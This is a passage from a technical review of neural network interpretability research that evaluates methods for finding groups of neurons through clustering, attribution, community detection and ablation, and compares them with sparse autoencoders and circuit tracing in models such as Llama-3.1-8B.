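over the n groups. If the groups were no different from random ones, F would be about 0.98. A high F means that unusually many groups did very well, but not that most did. If a third of the groups beat all their random counterparts and the other two thirds lost to all of theirs, F would be 1.25. Hod and colleagues therefore also compared the groups with random ones on average, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 1 means no difference and 1.05 means about 10% higher.

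The table shows both measures for groups formed from activations across the whole network. The last column gives only the average.

| Network | Importance, F | Importance, average | Response to one image, F | Response to one image, average | Gap between classes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 1.02 | 0.65 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 1.73 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
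| VGG, small photographs | 1.40 | 0.93 | 2.34 | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.89 | 1.13 | 1.82 | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.87 | 1.05 | – |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.30 | 0.98 | – | – | 0.98 |

Hod and colleagues tested importance in five networks, and in all of them more groups than expected were highly important. But the average group was clearly more important than a random one only in VGG-16. Clustering therefore finds some unusually important groups among many ordinary ones. The results support using it to screen a network for groups worth studying, as Hod and colleagues recommend, but not the stronger idea that the whole network consists of such groups.

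The groups were generally easier to activate with a single image than random groups were, though on average this was not true in the small convolutional network. Removing them did not selectively affect particular classes. The difference in effect between classes was smaller on average than for random groups, in every network and with every clustering method. Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups respond to image features that do not correspond to a class. This is plausible, since many classes share edges, textures and parts such as legs. Groups formed from weights did about as well overall as groups formed from activations, much as Zhang and colleagues found in T5.

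Duplicate neurons might explain some of the coherence, because one image can easily activate five copies of the same neuron. Hod and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that duplicates explain all of it. Groups formed from activations should contain more duplicates, yet they did not reliably do better. The results also persisted in a version of the VGG network trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which encourages networks to store the same information in several neurons.

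Neither reason is decisive. The largest difference from random groups, 1.33 in the table, occurred in a network trained with dropout, and only when the groups came from activations, which is where duplicates are most likely. The appendix gives nearly the same figures for removing neurons and for generating images in the version without dropout. One set is presumably a copying error, so the second reason is hard to check. Comparing with random groups can't show whether duplicates explain the difference, because random groups contain few duplicates.

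A more direct test uses a network where the expected groups are known in advance. Hod and colleagues trained networks to take a picture of two narrow digits side by side and output the last digit of their sum. The task needs information from both halves of the picture, so separate groups for each half would make sense. Almost all the groups in the first layer responded mainly to one half, and did so more clearly than random groups. This is good evidence that the clustering can find groups of neurons with different functions when they exist, at least in a small network.

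### Chance, matching and training

The number of random groups limits what a comparison can show about any one group. A group that is no different from its 19 random counterparts still has a one in 20 chance of beating them all. Among 100 such groups, about five would beat all of theirs, and a researcher who reported only those five would seem to have strong evidence. With 999 random counterparts for each group, the expected number would fall from five to 0.1. Testing all the groups together, as Hod and colleagues did, also avoids the problem.

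Random groups should resemble the real one in every way that could affect the score, apart from the relationship being tested. At a minimum, they should match it in size and layer. How active the neurons are can also matter, as in the masking experiments with functional networks.

Researchers can also test whether training produced the group by running the whole procedure on a network with the same architecture and random weights, a control that others have applied to sparse autoencoders. Some neurons in such a network have similar input weights by chance and will be active together. Others may all respond to something as simple as the brightness of an image. A clustering algorithm will therefore find groups in this network too, and some of them may even fit a label.

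If the groups in the trained network score no higher than groups from an untrained network, their coherence is not evidence of anything the network learned. The comparison is fair only if the untrained network goes through the same clustering, a step the study of T5 omitted.

### Removing a group

Ablation is the simplest way to test whether the model uses a group. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) used it on groups of neurons in GPT-2 Large. Its method starts from a concept chosen in advance, so it can test an idea about the model but can't discover a concept nobody thought of.

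For gender, the researchers averaged the model's final-layer vectors over 2,000 sentences from biographies that fitted male stereotypes, and fed the average back into the model as input. They then removed one neuron at a time and measured how the probabilities of words such as "he", "father" and "king" changed, compared with words such as "she", "mother" and "queen". They did the same for female stereotypes.

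Removing the 11 neurons ranked highest for male words reduced the model's accuracy on men's biographies from 98% to 5%, while its accuracy on women's biographies rose from 95% to 99%. Removing the 11 ranked highest for female words reduced accuracy to 3% for women, while accuracy for men was 97%. As with the weekday neurons, each set acts as a control for the other, showing that the effects are specific. However, Kavuri and colleagues selected the neurons for their influence on gendered words and then tested them on gendered words. The result shows that a few neurons strongly control which words the model chooses, but not that they represent gender more generally.

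To test whole clusters, the researchers measured each neuron's activation on the average vector and applied k-means to these numbers. Unlike grouping by co-activation, this method can put two neurons in the same cluster because they are about equally active on one artificial input, even if they are never active together on real text. The researchers then removed the cluster whose neurons had the largest average effect on the chosen words.

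This time accuracy fell for both genders. At the most extreme setting, labelled 100, it was 17% for men and 10% for women. (The paper describes the settings both as numbers of clusters and as numbers of neurons removed.) Kavuri and colleagues infer that the neurons connect gender with pronouns. But in the task they describe, the model only chooses between male and female, so a model that had lost all information about gender would average about 50%. An average of 13% would mean that the model usually chose the wrong gender, or that the scoring differed from the description. The experiment also includes no random clusters for comparison, so it gives little evidence that the clusters are meaningful units.

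Another weakness is that their experiment on hate speech didn't show that the neurons were specific to that concept. They removed ten neurons and measured the probability of the correct last token in ten hateful sentences, taken from the same 2,000 they had used to find the neurons. The average probability fell to about 0.0005%. Removing the ten most active neurons, regardless of concept, reduced it to 0.7%. Such large effects suggest general damage to the model. To show that the neurons were specific to hate speech, the researchers would have needed to test new hateful sentences and harmless ones, and find that the model still completed the harmless ones correctly.

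Ablation alone can also miss a group that the model normally uses, because removing the group may change nothing if other neurons can supply the same information. Keeping the group and removing the other neurons tests whether the group is sufficient, as Shilov and colleagues do on a large scale.

Mueller and colleagues show why measuring effects on other concepts is useful even when a representation seems to track only one. Most of their sparse autoencoder features tracked only one of the four properties. They then set the best feature for each value, such as past tense or positive sentiment, to five times its highest normal activation. To measure selectivity, they divided the change in the intended value by the total change in all the values of unrelated properties. When the paired values had a correlation of 0.1 in training, average selectivity in Gemma-2-2B was between 0.25 and 0.45 for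 three kinds of autoencoder. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one, though they are spread over seven to nine values. The unusually strong intervention may explain some of these unintended changes.

When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The features did not interfere with each other, but each still changed several properties. Similarly, two neuron groups might share no neurons and still both affect tense and sentiment, so this doesn't establish that the groups have separate functions.

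## Grouping neurons by their joint effect on the output

Researchers usually group neurons by their activations and then measure each group's effect on the output. In small networks, grouping neurons by their effects on the output instead produces different groups. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, studied 249 networks that recognise handwritten digits, and grouped the 64 neurons of each hidden layer in eight ways. Four of these compare how two neurons respond to inputs, for example by their covariance. The other four compare how the neurons affect the output, for example whether small changes in them would change the network's ten output scores in similar ways. Groups formed from responses usually agreed well with one another, as did groups formed from effects, but the two kinds agreed little with each other. Training reduced the difference only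 slightly.

In November 2026, Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire combined the two ideas in a method they call neuron community discovery. It groups neurons that repeatedly matter for a language model's prediction on the same prompts. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and tested the groups by ablation on millions of new prompts.

### Estimating every neuron's effect at once

For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues look only at the final token, where the model predicts what comes next. They give neuron j the attribution

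|aⱼ × ∂ log p / ∂aⱼ|,

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the token the model considers most likely. The derivative measures how fast log p changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much log p would change if the activation were zero. For example, if a neuron's activation is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, the estimate is 0.6, which means that removing the neuron would multiply p by about e⁻⁰·⁶, or 0.55. Taking the absolute value gives the same score to a neuron that supports the prediction and one that opposes it equally strongly.

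The estimate is approximate because it assumes that log p changes at a constant rate as a neuron's activation is reduced to zero. But it is fast, since one run of the model and one backward pass give the attributions of all the neurons. Removing neurons one at a time would take an extra run for each of the 430,080 neurons in the first 30 layers, for every prompt.

Half of the ten million prompts come from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical text. The researchers keep the five neurons with the highest attributions in each layer and link them by the co-occurrence z-score described earlier. They leave out the last two layers, where even a single prediction seems to depend on more neurons.

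### A check against known addition neurons

Shilov and colleagues tested whether attribution picks the right neurons by comparing it with an earlier, more laborious search in the same model. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

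To find the neurons, Feucht and colleagues first trained a small set of directions in the residual stream to carry the answer, so that copying the values along these directions from one prompt to another would change the second prompt's answer in the expected way. They then looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors lie largely along these directions, and found 28 for ordinary addition. Apart from one outlier, the neurons they found for months, weekdays and hours were all among these 28.

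Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while removing the layer's other 14,308 neurons reduced it only to 86%. Each of the 28 neurons' activations rises and falls with the sum over a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, so the neurons divide into smaller clusters by period. The cluster with period 2 has two neurons, one active for odd sums and the other for some even sums, which push the residual stream in opposite directions. Without them, the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

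These two neurons perform one function together, but a method based on co-activation would not link them because they are active on different sums. A method based on attribution would not link them either, because a neuron with zero activation also has zero attribution. The two neurons could still end up in the same group if both had strong links to other addition neurons.

Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons of layer 18 by their average attribution over 256 prompts of each type, then counted how many of the known neurons for that type were in the top 40. They found 17 of 28 for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty random neurons would contain, on average, fewer than one of the known neurons for any type. Attribution is a good way to find candidates, although the top 40 still missed 11 of the 28 addition neurons.

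### Dividing the graph with the Leiden algorithm

The next step is to find sets of neurons with strong links to one another. Researchers call this community detection, and they need a score that says how good a given division is. Shilov and colleagues use the Constant Potts Model, which Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011) introduced in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*. It adds up

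W − γ × n(n − 1)/2

over all groups, where n is the number of neurons in a group and W is the total weight of the links between them. Since n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, each pair costs γ and earns the weight of its link. The number γ is called the resolution.

Suppose six neurons form two triplets. Every link within a triplet has weight 300, and every link between the triplets has weight 100. Keeping all six neurons together scores 2,700 − 15γ, and separating the triplets scores 1,800 − 6γ. The first score is larger if γ is below 100, so the best division is one group of six at a resolution of γ = 64 and two groups of three at γ = 128. At γ = 512, γ is larger than every link's weight, so each neuron is in its own group. In general, two sets of neurons stay separate if the average weight of the links between them is less than γ.

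The older and more popular score, modularity, replaces the constant γ with the number of links expected from the whole network. This can merge small groups just because the network is large, which would be a serious drawback when searching for six neurons among hundreds of thousands. The Constant Potts Model avoids this problem but requires choosing γ. Shilov and colleagues use six values, from 32 to 1,024, and pool the groups they find. By the z-score formula given earlier, with ten million prompts, average links of 32, 256 and 1,024 correspond to correlations of about 0.01, 0.08 and 0.32. These correlations are between neurons' appearances on the top-five lists, so even the strictest setting accepts neurons that often appear there separately.

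Finding the best division exactly is not feasible for a large network. A popular shortcut, the Louvain algorithm, starts with every neuron in its own group, moves neurons one at a time to whichever group improves the score most, then treats each group as a single node and repeats. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, showed that a group can become disconnected when a neuron linking its two halves moves to another group. The algorithm can't separate the halves later because it moves only whole nodes. In their experiments, up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected.

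The Leiden algorithm checks each group for well-connected parts before turning it into a node, and lets the parts move separately afterwards. It guarantees that every group is connected, but not that the division is the best possible or that the neurons in a group do anything together.

After dividing the graph, Shilov and colleagues remove 17 "always on" neurons, which are among the five most important in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. They keep groups of up to 128 neurons for testing.

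### Three causal tests

The tests compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after an intervention. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p log(p / q),

where p is a token's original probability, q is its probability after the intervention, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if nothing changes. If the model was originally certain of one token, D is simply −log q, so a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability has fallen to 82%, and 0.7 means that it has fallen to 50%.

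For a group and a set of layers that contain some of its neurons, the researchers carry out three interventions at the final token:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | the group | D is at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | all except the group and the always-on neurons | D is at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | all except the always-on neurons | D is at least 0.7 |

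The third test rules out cases where the chosen layers hardly affect a prediction. In those cases, the model would give nearly the same answer whichever of their neurons were kept, so any group would seem sufficient.

A group explains a prompt if it passes all three tests for the same set of layers. The researchers list the layers that contain the group's neurons and try every unbroken stretch of that list, including the whole list. A group with neurons in six layers therefore has 21 chances to pass on each prompt. Trying many stretches makes sense if a group matters in different layers on different prompts, but it also increases the number of groups that pass by luck.

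Success on all three tests still gives only a partial explanation, because attention and the MLP layers outside the chosen set run as usual and may do most of the computation the prediction requires.

### Six neurons for "an"

One group helps the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after the article "an". The full group passes the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which end in "an". To find out how often the group matters when "an" occurs, Shilov and colleagues also drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without checking whether the group passed on them. They tested the six neurons from the group that are in layers 2 to 14, each in a different layer.

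| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's original probability averaged 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is large. For example, removing the six neurons changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little, but random neurons are a weak control here, as in earlier experiments. Six other neurons with high attributions on the same prompts would be a better control.

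The sufficiency result is more impressive, because removing all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers leaves most predictions almost unchanged. Removing the six neurons has a larger median effect than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers. This may be because some of the other neurons promote words that would suit the sentence but begin with a consonant, and the six neurons normally outweigh them.

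On a few prompts, the six neurons make little difference. After "to give you an", the word "example" is so likely that the model can predict it without them.

### Replaceable members, and one that is not

Shilov and colleagues then took 100 prompts on which the group passes, removed all neurons in the six layers except the group's six members and the always-on neurons, and tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing those six members.

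| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 alone | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the largest effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing because the others can compensate. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. A researcher who removed these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Attribution also evaluates neurons one at a time, but the method only requires each neuron to rank among the five highest in its layer, and a neuron with a small individual effect can still do so.

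The results also show that a group can be necessary and sufficient without being as small as possible. On these prompts, the neurons in layers 5 and 14 do almost as well as all six. The tests therefore don't establish that the six neurons are "the" mechanism for "an".

The members of a second group differ much more in importance. Its seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, help the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. In a prompt about a malicious program disguised as a file called Delta.exe, the model predicts "Delta" with certainty, but without the group it predicts "location". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the group's mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron is indispensable, but it may not be sufficient on its own. Attention is known to help models copy from earlier text, but Shilov and colleagues did not test how the group interacts with attention.

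Redundancy of this kind is common in other models too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) responds to a demonstration in Cammarata's essay, where Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons connected with the film. Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group on similar two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. In each test, Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from the first step of the question, whose answer is Simba.

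The full group made the model prefer the first-step answer on 28 of the 32 questions the models could originally answer. In each of these 28 cases, a subset of one to eight neurons was enough. In 17 of them, at least two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, perhaps because a smaller effect was then enough to change it. The models are small and the questions few, so the exact proportions mean little. But the results are a reason to report which parts of a group are sufficient, as well as the effect of the whole group.

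### What setting neurons to zero leaves open

Yavuz also found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B whose activity affected the model's choice between two capital cities but didn't seem to carry information about which city was correct. Ablating them by setting their activations to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with those from a question about another country also had almost no effect, and the activations were nearly the same for all the questions.

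Shilov and colleagues set neurons to zero in all three of their tests, so the same possibility arises. How much it matters depends on what a group is supposed to do. If the six neurons for "an" push the output towards vowels by the same amount every time, that constant push is their function, and activations from a different prompt ending in "an" should work equally well.

A researcher could replace the copying group's activations with those from a prompt where the model copies a different name. If the model still predicted "Delta", the neurons would only trigger copying, and another part of the model would supply the name. If it predicted the other name, the neurons would encode the name itself. Setting the activations to zero can't distinguish these two explanations.

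### What the groups do

The method finds thousands of groups, many of them with fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers. These examples show the model's first choice with and without a group:

| Apparent job | Neurons | End of the prompt | With the group | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
| Choose the ending of an ordinal number | 21 | "Last updated date: 22" | nd | th |
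| Complete "each other" | 6 | "farmers often come together to help" | each | their |
| Multiply and divide | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |

The method also found the addition mechanism again, this time as a group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19. Since the earlier search found 28 neurons in layer 18 alone, the new group contains only a small part of the mechanism, but it still passes the tests on a range of sums.

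To see which functions are common, Shilov and colleagues labelled the 5,281 groups found at a resolution of 256 that explained at least ten new prompts. For each group, they gave an AI model up to 100 of these prompts, with the predictions before and after ablation, and asked it to choose a label. The labels fall into eight classes. The middle column shows how many prompts at least one of the labelled groups explains.

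| Class | Share of explained prompts | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Sub-word completion | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

The second class includes groups that make a specific word less likely. Removing one such group makes the word "fractions" far more likely where it doesn't belong. There are few grammar groups, but they explain many prompts because words like "an" and "there" are common.

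Only 9% of the groups concern a topic such as football or abstract algebra, whereas the modules that Yu and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 mostly represented subjects and formats. These results are compatible, because a model may have both kinds of group and the choice of measurement determines which kind a researcher will see. Yu and colleagues averaged activations over whole texts, which favours whatever stays the same throughout a text, while Shilov and colleagues measured effects on one token, which favours whatever determines the next word.

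The percentages are rough. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be wrong or too broad, and they treat the classes only as an illustration. The instructions also gave the AI model expected frequencies for two of the labels, based on an earlier review by hand. One of those labels belongs to the token suppression class, so the instructions may have influenced that class's share.

### How much the groups explain

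For 10.3% of new prompts of the same kind, a group explains the contribution of at least one layer. This share falls when a single group must explain more layers at once or when the groups must be smaller.

| Largest group allowed | Layers that one group must explain | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | at least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | at least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | at least 12 | 3.3% |
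| 16 neurons | at least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | at least 8 | 2.5% |

The six resolutions together explained almost twice as many prompts as the best single resolution, 256, which explained 5.7%. Adding eight more raised the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so something other than the choice of resolution limits coverage.

The remaining 90% of prompts may include some where removing the tested layers changes the prediction too little to pass the layer-necessity test. Those prompts are not evidence against neuron groups, because they leave nothing for a group to explain. But the 10.3% includes even prompts where the group accounts for only one of the model's 32 layers, so the 3.3% better reflects how often a small group accounts for a substantial part of the computation.

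### Activation compared with attribution

Shilov and colleagues also repeated the search with other ways of choosing the top five neurons in each layer. They formed the groups using one million prompts and tested them on about 850,000. This comparison is the most direct evidence so far on whether co-activation finds neurons that work together. The table shows how many prompts the first 10,000 groups explained.

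| How neurons were scored | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top token's log probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the token that really came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
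| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

All the scores ignore signs. Standardising the activations (converting them to z-scores) didn't help here, so differences in scale between neurons can't be the main reason activation alone did badly.

The product of activation and gradient did much better than either alone. A neuron has to be active to affect the prediction, but most active neurons have little influence on any particular next token, and the gradient identifies the ones that have more. So the best groups in this comparison still consist of neurons that are active together, but that activity must also influence the prediction.

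The shuffled groups explain slightly more prompts than the groups based on activation alone, but they are not random in the usual sense. The researchers took the groups that the best method had found, kept those that explained at least one prompt, and exchanged neurons between them within each layer. Every neuron in the shuffled groups therefore came from a group that had already passed the causal tests. Some shuffled groups may pass because they contain one neuron that accounts for most of the effect, like the one in layer 23 that is essential for copying. The groups based on activation alone were not built from neurons preselected in this way.

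The shuffled groups are a good control for grouping by joint effect because they have the same sizes and layers as the real groups and use each neuron equally often. The difference between 9.94% and 2.91% therefore shows that it matters which neurons are grouped together. Co-activation groups could be tested in a similar way, by shuffling neurons between them. If coverage then fell from 2.7% to nearly zero, that would show that co-activation contains some information about which neurons work together, even though it finds few of the important ones.

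A second limit is that a group passes the tests only if it controls the next token, so a group with a clear and reliable meaning can still fail on most of the prompts that activate it. Suppose a group is active on every text about football and on nothing else. It might affect the next word after "The referee looked at the", but it almost certainly won't after "United States of", even in a text about football. The group may also affect later predictions, which the tests don't measure, because attention lets later tokens use what the neurons add at the current one.

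The comparison is therefore strong evidence that co-activation is a poor way to find neurons that jointly determine the next token. It did not test whether co-active neurons share a meaning or help clarify the meaning of a mixed neuron. That would require labelling both kinds of group and measuring how well the labels predict activations on new text. The comparison also used only the five most active neurons per layer at a single token, so methods that correlate activations over whole texts might give different results.

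### Behaviours the search can miss

Shilov and colleagues list several reasons why the method may miss a real mechanism. One is that they record and change activations only at the final token. When a model completes "2+5=", for example, some neurons may process the numbers where they appear and others may add them at the equals sign. The method could find the second group but not its connection with the first.

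The Leiden algorithm also puts each neuron in only one group at each resolution. If two mechanisms share a neuron, as the features for days of the week did in GPT-2 Large, the algorithm either assigns the neuron to one of them or merges the two. Pooling six resolutions lets a neuron appear in several groups, but these are usually coarser and finer versions of the same division. Shilov and colleagues suggest that future work allow groups to overlap.

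The groups also depend on the text used to discover them, and the researchers found the method sensitive to this choice. Although nobody told the algorithm what to look for, the researchers added about half a million prompts of particular kinds to the text, including computer code, quiz questions and changes of language, because they expected small groups of neurons to handle these. They tested the groups on new prompts from nearly the same mixture, so it is unclear how well the groups would explain predictions in other text, such as ordinary conversation.

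The method is especially likely to miss rare behaviours, because it can link two neurons only if they appear together on at least five prompts. Shilov and colleagues speculate that training may reserve small sets of neurons for computations that are frequent and need an exact answer, such as grammatical agreement or closing a bracket. Their results fit this idea, but a search that finds frequent behaviours more easily would produce a similar list even if rare behaviours also had dedicated neurons.

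## Neuron groups compared with learned dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and neuron groups both address the problem that many single neurons are hard to describe. Few studies compare the two directly. Most instead compare the dictionary an SAE learns with single neurons, or with neurons that researchers selected for one task, so their results are only indirect evidence about groups.

### How an SAE learns its directions

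Given a layer's activation vector a, an SAE computes a sparse code z and a reconstruction a′:

z = ReLU(Wa + b), then a′ = Dz + c.

The columns of D are the feature directions, as before. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to reduce

|a − a′|² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of features. A larger α leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. The columns of D must have length one, because otherwise training could shrink every z and lengthen the columns to compensate. Many newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries of z.

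Training an SAE takes a lot of data and some judgement. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret. They also had to reset features that had stopped responding to anything, and they found no satisfactory metric for whether an SAE is working. A typical SAE covers one layer of one model, so each layer needs its own. Arora and colleagues add that using dictionaries to follow a model through its training takes extra computation, whereas the neurons are there at every stage.

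Grouping neurons also takes a lot of data, since Shilov and colleagues needed ten million prompts. Most researchers studying popular models don't have to train an SAE, because public collections such as Llama Scope and Gemma Scope provide them. The resources needed to train one are therefore a serious objection mainly for new models and models still in training.

### Concepts that share neurons

The best argument for a dictionary is that it can separate concepts that activate the same neurons. Suppose concept A raises neuron 1 to 2 and neuron 2 to 1, while concept B raises neuron 1 to 1 and neuron 2 to 2. Both concepts produce the same list of active neurons, but a dictionary with one direction along (2, 1) and another along (1, 2) can distinguish them. A researcher could also distinguish them by giving the neurons in a group different weights, but the result would be a small dictionary.

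In the 512-neuron layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, a method that puts each neuron in exactly one group could form at most 512 groups. If groups can overlap, there are 130,816 possible pairs of neurons alone, almost as many as the directions in the largest dictionary. A more serious limit is that group membership ignores the proportions in which neurons activate. It is unclear how often this matters in practice, but membership alone was enough to distinguish the days of the week in GPT-2 Large.

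A dictionary flexible enough to separate anything might find distinctions that the model cannot use. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over stronger dictionary-fitting algorithms partly for this reason. An SAE finds its features with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, much like an MLP layer, so the model could plausibly use whatever features the SAE finds. They still take no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

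### What each description leaves out

Neurons have the advantage of being the network's own parts, whereas an SAE's reconstruction a′ only approximates a. The error, a − a′, can matter to an explanation. When Arora and colleagues traced circuits of SAE features, they followed the usual practice of including this error in the circuit if its attribution was high enough.

A neuron-based description has no reconstruction error only if it includes every neuron. A few groups leave out all the neurons outside them, which can be much more than an SAE leaves out. The groups that Shilov and colleagues found explained even one layer's contribution on only about a tenth of prompts. But a researcher can examine the neurons left out next.

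One objection to the claim that neurons are the parts the model really uses is that later layers don't read them separately. The nonlinearity acts on one neuron at a time, but later layers read the residual stream, where the neurons' output vectors have already been added together. If a later layer responds to a particular sum of those vectors, a direction that combines the neurons describes what it reads better than any single neuron does. Directions may therefore be the natural units for describing what the next layer reads, although neurons are the natural units for describing how a layer computes its output.

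### Why neuron circuits had looked larger

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts, and the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task. Earlier studies had found that circuits made of neurons needed far more parts than circuits made of SAE features. This seemed to show that learned dictionaries describe the computation more compactly.

Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to two choices. The first was to treat the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its neurons. Using the activations instead made the circuits far smaller and closed most of the gap. The second was the attribution method. Most studies used integrated gradients, as NeurFlow does, but this method can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten needed by their version of integrated gradients.

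RelP takes gradients through a simplified copy of the model in which some quantities keep the values they have on the current input. These include the attention pattern, the scaling factor that normalises each vector, and the part of SiLU that makes it nonlinear. A gated neuron's activation then becomes

a = s × (g · h) × (u · h),

where s is constant. Doubling h would quadruple a, so multiplying h by the gradient of a gives 2a instead of a. Without a correction, attribution would double every time a path went through a gated neuron. RelP therefore halves the gradient there, which keeps the total attribution the same from layer to layer. The simplified copy serves only to choose neurons, and the tests run on the original model.

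The task was to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the verb should be "does" and not "do". For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. In the test, they set everything outside the circuit to its average activation and measured m, the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They then computed

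faithfulness = (m for the circuit − m for nothing) / (m for the full model − m for nothing),

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If m is 4 in the full model, 0 for nothing and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. A second score, completeness, does the same calculation after averaging the circuit and leaving everything else alone. It should be close to zero, because a circuit that contains everything relevant leaves nothing behind that could still choose the verb.

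In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both measures. Arora and colleagues summarise the result by saying that a circuit of roughly 100 neurons is enough to control the behaviour. They count a neuron separately at each token, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. Circuits of the same size made from SAE features did about equally well. Results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with SAEs of different widths.

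This removes the main evidence that dictionaries give smaller circuits, at least for grammatical agreement, but it doesn't show that the neurons are easier to understand. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections between them to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

Finding these circuits also requires choosing a task first. Attribution picks the neurons that matter for one measurement, such as the choice between "does" and "do", and gives little information about what they do on other text. An SAE's features and neuron groups formed from general text can both be found without choosing a task.

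### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied a task that takes two steps of reasoning. They gave 50 questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", to a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for conversation. A model could answer this example by first getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold. Using existing automatic descriptions, the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful ones and sorted them into six clusters:

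| Cluster | Neurons |
|---|---|
| The idea of a capital | 6 |
| The idea of a state | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Producing the name of a capital | 4 |
| Producing "Austin" | 3 |

Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found the same six categories in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate what MLP layers compute. The agreement between two such different methods is reassuring, though Arora and colleagues already knew the categories when they sorted the neurons.

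The researchers tested the clusters by multiplying each one's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Five of the six clusters changed the model's first choice in the expected way, but the "state" cluster did not. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Because the researchers chose a factor for each cluster, the experiment shows that the clusters can have these effects but not how consistently they do.

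One experiment scaled the activation of a single neuron from the "name of a capital" cluster by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. On most questions, this could change the model's first choice from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". One neuron can therefore control a whole step of the reasoning, and finding it did not require a dictionary.

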